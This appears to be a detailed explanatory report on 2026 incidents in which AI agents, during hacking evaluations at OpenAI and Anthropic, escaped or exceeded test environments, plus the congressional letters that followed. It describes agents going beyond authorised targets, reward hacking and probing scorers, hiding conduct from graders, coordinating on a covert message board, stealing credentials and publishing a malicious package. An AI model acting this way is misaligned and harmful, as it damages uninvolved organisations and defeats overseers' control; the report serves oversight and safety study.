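# The House Democrats' letters of August 2026 on AI agents that escaped tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

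## The three letters of 10 August 2026 and the background to them

On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 30 other House Democrats signed three letters about AI systems that had hacked real organisations during security tests, though not all of them signed every letter. In one letter they asked Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, to hold open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. In the other two they questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They asked both companies to answer by 24 August, and also asked each to publish its logs, the records of what the models wrote and did during the tests. Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline, according to a follow-up letter from Casar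 (2026). OpenAI also replied, but Casar told the company in a separate follow-up that its response had left key questions unanswered.

The letters came after three weeks of disclosures. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a closed test environment and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Anthropic then searched its records and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Meta and a British government testing body disclosed further incidents in the first week of August.

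### What the members asked for, and who signed

| | Speaker letter | OpenAI letter | Anthropic letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Mike Johnson | Sam Altman | Dario Amodei |
| Led by | Casar and Delia Ramirez | Casar and Doris Matsui | Casar and Doris Matsui |
| Signatures | 19 | 29 | 22 |
| Request | Open hearings with AI chief executives under oath | Logs, and answers to 23 numbered questions | Logs, and answers to 17 numbered questions |
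| Deadline | None ("immediately") | 24 August | 24 August |

Only the Speaker letter contains a request for sworn testimony. In it, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for "the CEOs of the largest AI companies" without naming Altman or Amodei. The letter mentions OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies whose models had hacked others, but the request could also cover the head of Meta or Google. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the members wanted hearings with Altman and Amodei. The mistake is understandable, because in an interview included in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026), Casar had called the incidents "an emergency" and said he wanted both men to testify.

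The Speaker letter also has a wider subject than the other two. Its signers wanted Congress to hear from independent experts, and they raised the prospect of AI putting millions of Americans out of work. The company letters are about the incidents. In the OpenAI letter, which Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026) published, the members wrote that Congress "must hold oversight hearings", and the Anthropic letter has the same sentence with the company's name changed. But they did not ask either chief executive to appear. They asked the companies for documents and answers, which a company can supply without a committee hearing.

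Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the organised left wing of the House Democrats, and sits on the House education and labour committee and the oversight committee, according to his office's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). Ramirez, of Illinois, is the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. She was on planned medical leave when the letter to Speaker Johnson went out, and her office presented it as work her staff had done in her absence (*Ramirez, Casar Lead Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). Matsui, a California Democrat, co-led both letters to the companies but did not sign the one to Johnson.

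The signature pages list 29 people on the OpenAI letter, 22 on the Anthropic letter and 19 on the Speaker letter, for a total of 31 different names. Everyone who signed the Anthropic letter also signed the OpenAI letter. Seventeen members signed all three letters. Five, including Matsui, signed both company letters but not the Speaker letter, and seven signed only the OpenAI letter. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan and Eleanor Holmes Norton, the delegate for the District of Columbia, signed only the Speaker letter. Two published counts are one higher than those on the signature pages. MeriTalk gave 23 signers for the Anthropic letter, and Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents* gave 20 for the Speaker letter.

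### How AI companies test models for hacking

An AI agent is the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it works on a task by itself instead of answering one message at a time. Software gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, returns the result of each action to it, and lets it continue for many steps without a person approving each one. The text in which the model works through the problem is called its reasoning trace. Investigators rely heavily on it when they try to reconstruct why an agent did something.

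Before releasing a model, developers run cyber evaluations to measure how well it can find and exploit security weaknesses and to decide what protections the public version needs. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which human security specialists also train on. As Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes it, testers give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret text, the flag, is on another machine on the network. The model must break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Anthropic began such testing in February 2025 with 40 challenges. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,006 past runs in which a model could have reached the internet.

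In an exercise of this kind, testers instruct an agent to attack something, so they run it in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from everything outside it. Few sandboxes are completely sealed, because an agent often needs to install software to do its work. OpenAI explained in the technical report it published later in August that each run got its own isolated container, and that agents fetched software packages from a store inside OpenAI's network instead of contacting public sites. The store, which ran on a product called Artifactory, was the one narrow, supervised opening, and OpenAI's agents eventually got out through it.

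Testers also switch off many of a model's production safeguards, the protections that surround it in public use. These include monitoring for misuse and classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. With the filters on, testers could not tell whether an attack failed because the model lacked the skill or because a filter stopped it. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it ran its evaluation without these classifiers to estimate "maximal cyber capabilities". Anthropic gave the same reason and added that the practice "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained." Anthropic also said that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did in the tests.

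But "safeguards off" meant different things at the two companies. In Anthropic's three incidents, the Claude models ran without external filters and monitoring but kept their safety training. OpenAI described its models as having "reduced cyber refusals", meaning that they were less likely than a public model to refuse hacking tasks. Both companies' testers had deliberately removed a layer of protection, so containing the models depended more on the sandbox.

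### Escapes and open connections

Containment failed in different ways in the summer's incidents, and accounts often don't distinguish between them. The Hugging Face break-in began during ExploitGym, an evaluation that OpenAI ran in its own test environment. The agents had no direct internet access, but they gained it by exploiting a zero-day, a software weakness unknown to those who could fix it, in Artifactory. This was a sandbox escape, meaning that the models broke through a barrier meant to contain them.

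Anthropic's three incidents happened in or through an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside security-testing company. The models had no barrier to defeat, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no access. Anthropic says the models mostly assumed that the real systems they came across were part of the exercise. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Irregular called the incident at Meta the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" and said it involved no sandbox escape.

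Some of the confusion comes from OpenAI's involvement in both kinds of incident. Its models also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August, noting that the incident was separate from the one at Hugging Face. So Irregular's error played a part in incidents at all three companies, but not in the Hugging Face break-in. In the British case, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Some agents then used that access against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) stressed that no model had escaped its sandbox.

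The lawmakers' wording was inconsistent on this point. Rep. Greg Casar's office announced the Speaker letter by saying that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all "escaped test environments". Rozen (2026), in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*, likewise reported that both companies' agents had "broken out". The opening sentence of *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026) mistakenly names OpenAI instead of Anthropic. The members were more careful in the Anthropic letter itself (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026). They described the misconfiguration correctly and noted that the models had exploited no previously unknown weakness.

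The difference affects where to look for the fault. An escape raises questions about how capable the model was and why nobody noticed it working on the barrier. If the connection was already open, the first question is who was supposed to check the test machines. But the distinction covers only how the models reached the internet. In both cases, they then broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to any test, and one of Anthropic's models kept going after it had recognised that its target was real. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, but concedes that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp. The public knew most of this only from the companies and testers concerned, which is much of the reason the members wanted the logs.

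### Timeline, April to 10 August 2026

Most of the May and June dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, which the members did not yet have when they wrote. OpenAI staff had outlined those events at Black Hat, a computer security conference, five days before the letters.

- April: The earliest of the intrusions that Anthropic later found in its records take place.
- 8 May: An OpenAI agent in a training run tries to get through Artifactory to the internet and fails.
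- 12–13 May: OpenAI agents begin leaving one another notes in Artifactory, which turns into an improvised message board.
- 26 May: OpenAI agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory; around this time an internal team observes some of the activity.
- 26 June: Agents in an ExploitGym run obtain administrator credentials for Artifactory.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI staff, who trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue.
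- 5 July: OpenAI takes the compromised Artifactory system offline after heavy agent traffic has crashed it.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations.
- 8 July: Agents reach the public internet again, through a different weakness in Artifactory.
- 11–13 July: Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announces the intrusion in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), not yet knowing whose model was responsible.
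- 19 July: OpenAI detects suspicious activity inside its own network, and the next day it informs Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses publicly that its models carried out the attack.
- 23 July: Anthropic starts reviewing its past tests and halts all cyber evaluations the same day.
- 24 July: Anthropic identifies its three incidents.
- 27 July: Anthropic notifies Irregular and begins contacting the affected organisations.
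- 28 July: UK AISI detects its agents' activity, which had begun on 25 July, and contains it within about an hour.
- 29 July: Irregular tells OpenAI that OpenAI models reached a real website from Irregular's environment.
- 30 July: Anthropic publishes its account of the three incidents.
- 3 August: Fifteen Republican state attorneys general (2026) write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack.
- 3 August: The House Homeland Security Committee asks Altman for a briefing, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.
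- 4 August: UK AISI publishes its incident report, and OpenAI discloses its models' part in the UK AISI and Irregular incidents.
- 5 August: Meta discloses that one of its models hacked another company during a test run by Irregular.
- 5 August: OpenAI staff describe the events of May to July at Black Hat.
- 6 August: Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, writes to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security practices.
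- 7 August: OpenAI announces in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it cannot rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a coming model, and delays the release.
- 10 August: Senator Bernie Sanders calls on Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause the development of new models.
- 10 August: Casar and the other House Democrats send their three letters.

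## How OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted about 700 AI agents that took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenAI models, and OpenAI had set them a hacking test whose targets did not include Hugging Face. Over a weekend, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private code and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI, which found out on 20 July, a week after it had ended, although OpenAI staff had seen agents misusing the same internal software in May, June and early July.

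### The evaluation and the two models

ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents were taking, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) dates the ExploitGym paper to 11 May 2026. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, each task consists of a target program and one real vulnerability in it, which the model must use to take full control of the program. A model that gets in some other way fails. The notes give 869 tasks, while OpenAI gives 898. METR confirmed that the instructions limited each agent to its specified vulnerability, so they did not authorise an attack on anyone else.

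Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898, and METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. The developers did not include impossible tasks on purpose, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is exploitable. An agent with an impossible task and a large budget had little to try except cheating. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents later discussed with one another.

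The attack involved two models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already publicly available, and the other was an internal research model of similar scale that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the research model and about 5% to Sol. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI called the research model "an even more capable pre-release model", which made it sound like an upcoming product. A week later, the company said it was a prototype it had never meant to release. METR did not examine whether the prototype could have influenced public models indirectly, such as by generating their training data.

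Both models ran with the usual filters off. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many steps of the attack, but did not test this. After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments that gave the models the standing instructions and supporting software of its public products. With these in place, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold.

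### Warnings between May and July

The problems began in training tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store. On 12 May another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, found this more worrying than cheating only on hacking tests. In Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue* (2026), he compared it to a pupil who cheats in every class, not just computer class.

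By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using what other agents had posted there. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say in its technical report what the team did about it. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run with supervised web access also found six login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts about six weeks before it.

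On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning OpenAI's internal research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run had obtained administrator credentials for Artifactory, and they kept using that access until their traffic crashed the system late on 4 July.

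When responders investigated the crash on 5 July, they found proof that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced it with a rebuilt version that fixed the known weaknesses. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, but its responders had identified the board eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May.

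OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. It believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The repairs closed the route that agents had used before. But OpenAI had trained some of the research-model agents during the weeks when the message board and the internet connection were available, and on 8 July these agents found a new way to leave notes in Artifactory. By then, agents had already reached the public internet again.

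Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this history as a failure to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says only that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The decision of 27 June is easier to understand than the later one, because an agent scanning a network during a hacking test can appear to be doing its job. By 7 July, staff knew that agents had seized control of a system that was never one of their targets. They repaired the software and restarted the tests with the same research model before anyone had established why it behaved as it did.

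### From the test environment into Hugging Face

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the restarted tests and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent, stuck on an impossible task, found that it could leave messages for others in the rebuilt Artifactory. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages.

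The agents got online through another zero-day in Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found Hugging Face users' working credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal information. By the afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. OpenAI calculates that they went from a single server process to administrative access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

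OpenAI's technical report has the fullest list of what the agents reached. They ran commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud storage, private network and staff messaging platform. They also copied private files from CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. In one case they modified a private code repository and proposed a change to its code, but the proposed change never went into a release.

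Hugging Face described the damage more narrowly, because it was mainly telling its users whether they were affected. On 16 July it announced that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Later that month it reported that the only customer assets accessed were ExploitGym and CyberGym solutions stored in five datasets, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted. The two accounts are compatible, because customers lost little while the company itself lost source code and a large number of keys.

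OpenAI said the agents used four accounts on four services run by other companies, two of which they used to relay traffic or store data. One of the systems they broke into was a CyberGym application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider. Modal has said its own platform was not compromised.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running simultaneously, including the attack's most important coordinators. METR could not establish why, but suspects that an outside process killed them. Hugging Face ended the intrusion on 13 July by locking out the remaining agents, though most of the agents were already gone by then.

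### Who noticed, and when OpenAI disclosed it

A Hugging Face system that uses a language model to sort security alerts flagged the break-in. Investigators reconstructed it from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

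OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the public announcement, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity on their own network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory system. The match between the two companies' records is the best evidence that the attack came from OpenAI, because it does not depend on either company's word alone.

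OpenAI wrote in its public disclosure on 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity on OpenAI's own network on 19 July, but the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier, and OpenAI later acknowledged that nothing about the 19 July alert had initially pointed to Hugging Face. A reader of the disclosure could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face.

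An update on 28 July identified Artifactory as the models' way out, described the research model as a prototype and disclosed the accounts on other services. The next day, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, were examining the models' behaviour. On 5 August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat conference about the message boards, the July crash and the restart. They also disclosed that agents had later broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

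When the House members wrote on 10 August, they could already know that the attack had a history inside OpenAI, but not how many agents had taken part or what the agents had written in their reasoning traces. Previous accounts had suggested one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The answers came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own (Fortune, 2026).

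### METR's investigation

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. They worked from two sets of data:

- a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files;
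- about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including the unedited reasoning traces.

To check how complete the transcripts were, they randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

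Those counts are probably sound. METR's findings about what the agents were thinking are less certain. Its three investigators had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that these agents often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR did not catch Sol lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. The investigators could not query the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR stated that, except where noted in its report, the cuts contained nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The limits on METR's access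 were later a subject of dispute.

METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was outside the terms of the investigation. METR relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for technical details of the break-in. METR's report therefore gives little independent support for OpenAI's account of the warnings in May and June, the decision to continue on 27 June or the staff's response. OpenAI says the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings.

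### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI said from the start that the models were trying to get the answers. On 21 July it described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and in August it still wrote that they had tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept a false result.

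To pass a task, an agent had to hand in its secret flag. Agents on the board had already worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they did this within four hours. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They hoped to find details of the scorer on Hugging Face, in its code or in records of other models' attempts. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have cheated by handing in the flags they had generated, without attacking Hugging Face.

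METR's evidence for this comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. The analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. When it assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% were mainly after the scorer and about 30% solutions or records. METR did not check these classifications closely and warns that the two motives were often hard to separate. The files taken from Hugging Face do not show which motive was stronger, since an agent could have wanted the same dataset for either reason. METR's account is the better supported of the two because METR had read the reasoning traces and messages, but the evidence shows a difference of emphasis more than a clear division.

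The agents also knew that they were going beyond their task. One wrote that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, and a third avoided a step that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest. Such hesitation rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. METR also found that many agents looked for ways to disguise their conduct from the scorer, and that some succeeded in small trials. The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have regarded what they were doing as cheating, though Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee quoted in the article, may well be right that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

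Many of the agents were working for the group as much as for themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the rest. OpenAI attributes this partly to training. It had taught its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they extended the habit to unapproved channels.

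Training had also rewarded the models for breaking rules. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to give a social media post a particular time, but the website it was using had no such setting. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and the training process counted this as a success. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that OpenAI regarded the incident as a failure of alignment (what the models had learned to do) as much as of security. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot".

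### The break-in at OpenAI on 19 July

The alert that eventually led OpenAI to the Hugging Face break-in came from another intrusion, into OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI mentioned this intrusion at Black Hat and described it in detail on 26 August. On 19 July, agents in one run used a publicly known flaw in the operating system to take control of the machine running their test environment, then moved to connected machines. In a separate run, agents found a stolen signing key that other agents had left in Artifactory during the earlier attacks. The key still worked, and they used it to make themselves administrators again.

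These later agents ran on a different unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, whose release OpenAI delayed on 7 August. OpenAI stresses that the two models had gone through different final stages of training, which shape much of a model's behaviour. Even so, the problem affected more than the one prototype that OpenAI had locked away.

The agents gained full control of a cluster of OpenAI's cloud computers. They read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and opened connections that could have exposed part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to shut down the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Much of the damage happened during those five and a half hours. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way.

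OpenAI says none of this affected its products or customer data. METR could not examine the events of 19 July because they fell outside the period it reviewed, and Hugging Face was not involved, so the public account relies on OpenAI's word alone.

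## Anthropic's three incidents in Irregular's test environment

Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure. It found that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 runs. Four of the six involved the same company, so Anthropic reported three incidents. Each involved a different model and a different fictional scenario.

The two organisations Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July, and has since notified that organisation. It has not named any of the three. The earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months, as Casar later pointed out to the company.

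Almost everything publicly known about the incidents comes from Anthropic's reading of its own logs. The logs record each command and its result, so they are good evidence of what the models did. They are weaker evidence of why they did it, because the models' reasoning traces may be misleading. Anthropic's researchers have found that advanced models very often hide their real thinking, according to The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer assessment, correcting some details and conceding that in July it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed.

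### Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a particular user's name. Irregular designed the scenario to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company, according to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*. As in the other tests, Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

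In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 actions attacking the practice target without finding the name. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and came across a live website with almost the same name. It downloaded the email addresses of the site's 433 users, read user data and chat histories, found stored credentials, and deleted a user's account. The attack ended when the site's servers stopped responding.

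In July Anthropic described the damage as stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data, and called it the most serious impact of the three incidents. It did not mention the deleted account until September. The Record noted that taking such data could create legal risks under British and European data protection rules for Anthropic and the company it had attacked.

In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the website was real but did not stop. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It treated the shared name and its ability to reach the site from the test network as permission, and almost never considered whether the company had agreed to a test. The false statement in the prompt is a weaker excuse here than in the other incidents, because the model had already recognised that the business was real.

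Other AI models also found the site. Opus 4.7 came across accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. Irregular has confirmed that models from several of its customers attacked the same domain, which it described as little known and poorly secured.

### Mythos 5 and the malicious package

Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, had to break into a different fictional company. It found a document telling the company's new developers to install a particular package from PyPI, the public registry of packages for the programming language Python, but no package of that name existed. The model reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it and run its code. Anthropic does not know whether Irregular intended this solution, which would have been harmless on a simulated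 registry, but considers it plausible.

Getting a package onto the real PyPI took the model most of the run. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. When it could not find a free phone service, it tried to raise money for one by using credentials for online payment processors and searching for cryptocurrency. It eventually found a disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account, and published its package roughly 1,400 actions into the run.

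PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which routinely install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials to the model, which used them to enter that vendor's database. The model had no information about the vendor when it published the package.

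The Record's report on the July disclosure said the vendor might have set up the credentials as bait, but Anthropic's later assessment describes the database as live. The damage could have been much wider if ordinary developers had installed the package. The model was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

Mythos 5 had considered early on that it might be doing something seriously wrong. PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups made it suspect that it was on the real internet, and it wrote that publishing the package there would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then dismissed this doubt. According to Anthropic, it did not recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, and wrongly concluded that they were fake. It also took the systems' 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. When the security scanners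 began installing its package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic wrote in July that the model's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed about its surroundings. In September, the company said this incident worried it most.

### The research model and its missing target

The third model was an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release. It was still working on its practice target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for the missing machine and ended up on the public internet.

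Unlike Mythos 5, it spent a long time checking whether what it had found was real. It saw genuine security certificates, but also replies that seemed to come back too quickly for a real network, and it concluded it was inside a complete replica of the internet. It scanned about 9,000 targets and assumed that the machines near its own belonged to other competitors in the exercise. It tried to get into several and succeeded with one, a company's internet-facing application. Anthropic says the model used well-known techniques, such as reading passwords from an exposed debugging page. It then downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely.

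Hundreds of actions after it began attacking these machines, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped without human intervention. Frenkel's New York Times article, *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, describes this as a case in which the model chose not to pursue an attack, but the model had already broken in by the time it stopped.

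Anthropic presented the stop in July as a hopeful sign that newer models might behave better, but warned against drawing firm conclusions from three dissimilar cases. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model usually continued instead of stopping.

### The incident that the July review missed

Anthropic used AI agents to search its logs in July, and they missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest one Anthropic had reported.

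It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, again in an environment built by Irregular. The model had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It realised that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's testing software. It tried to quit seven more times. Between attempts, it found a way online, reached an outside party's machine and used a password it found there to gain administrator access. It changed the system's settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its text budget.

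After this discovery, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. It found no further cases as serious as these four.

### Why the test machines were online

Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines had internet access, which it blamed on a misconfiguration resulting from a misunderstanding between the two companies. Opus 4.7's machine had a direct connection, Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found during the exercise, and the research model sent its traffic through the practice targets. A simple check of the machine each model started on would probably have revealed only Opus 4.7's connection.

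The prompts made matters worse by falsely stating that the model had no internet access. A model that believes this has a reason to treat anything it reaches as part of the exercise, particularly since these tests often include realistic imitations of real systems. The prompts also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Irregular stresses that in the scenario with the clashing name, the instructions gave the target's name and internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, since instructions can name a target without forbidding the model to look elsewhere.

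Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) cites an unnamed source who explained the misunderstanding differently. The source said the environment had internet access to make the tests realistic, but the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. That would mean the access was deliberate, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that neither company knew about it, or with Irregular's statement that it had made the access available unintentionally. The companies' public accounts do not resolve this conflict.

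Whatever the origin of the connection, there was plenty of time to notice it. Each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. Anthropic listed several precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely:

- checking every route to the internet before the tests began;
- monitoring the logs while the models were running;
- reviewing the transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards.

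Anthropic went further in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, admitting that it had largely relied on the configuration of the environment as its only layer of defence. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Since April it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

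Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to confirm that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, and to have the model try to break out of it under close supervision. It also asks them to monitor each run live and end it if the model goes beyond its limits. The prompt should state those limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies if the machine turns out to have a connection.

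Another rule is that testers should make sure a challenge can be solved. This is directly relevant to the research model and the early Opus 4.6, which both searched elsewhere after losing their targets. OpenAI's agents had also been given impossible tasks before they attacked Hugging Face.

### Irregular's explanation

Irregular, founded in 2023, has about 45 employees and is based in Tel Aviv, according to Frenkel. It published an account on 14 August, four days after the House members sent their letters. The account mainly covers the name clash in the Opus 4.7 test. Irregular's engineers had picked a name they believed no real company used. They normally run a background check on such names, but in this case the check missed the real domain. Irregular attributed this to "human oversight", meaning a mistake.

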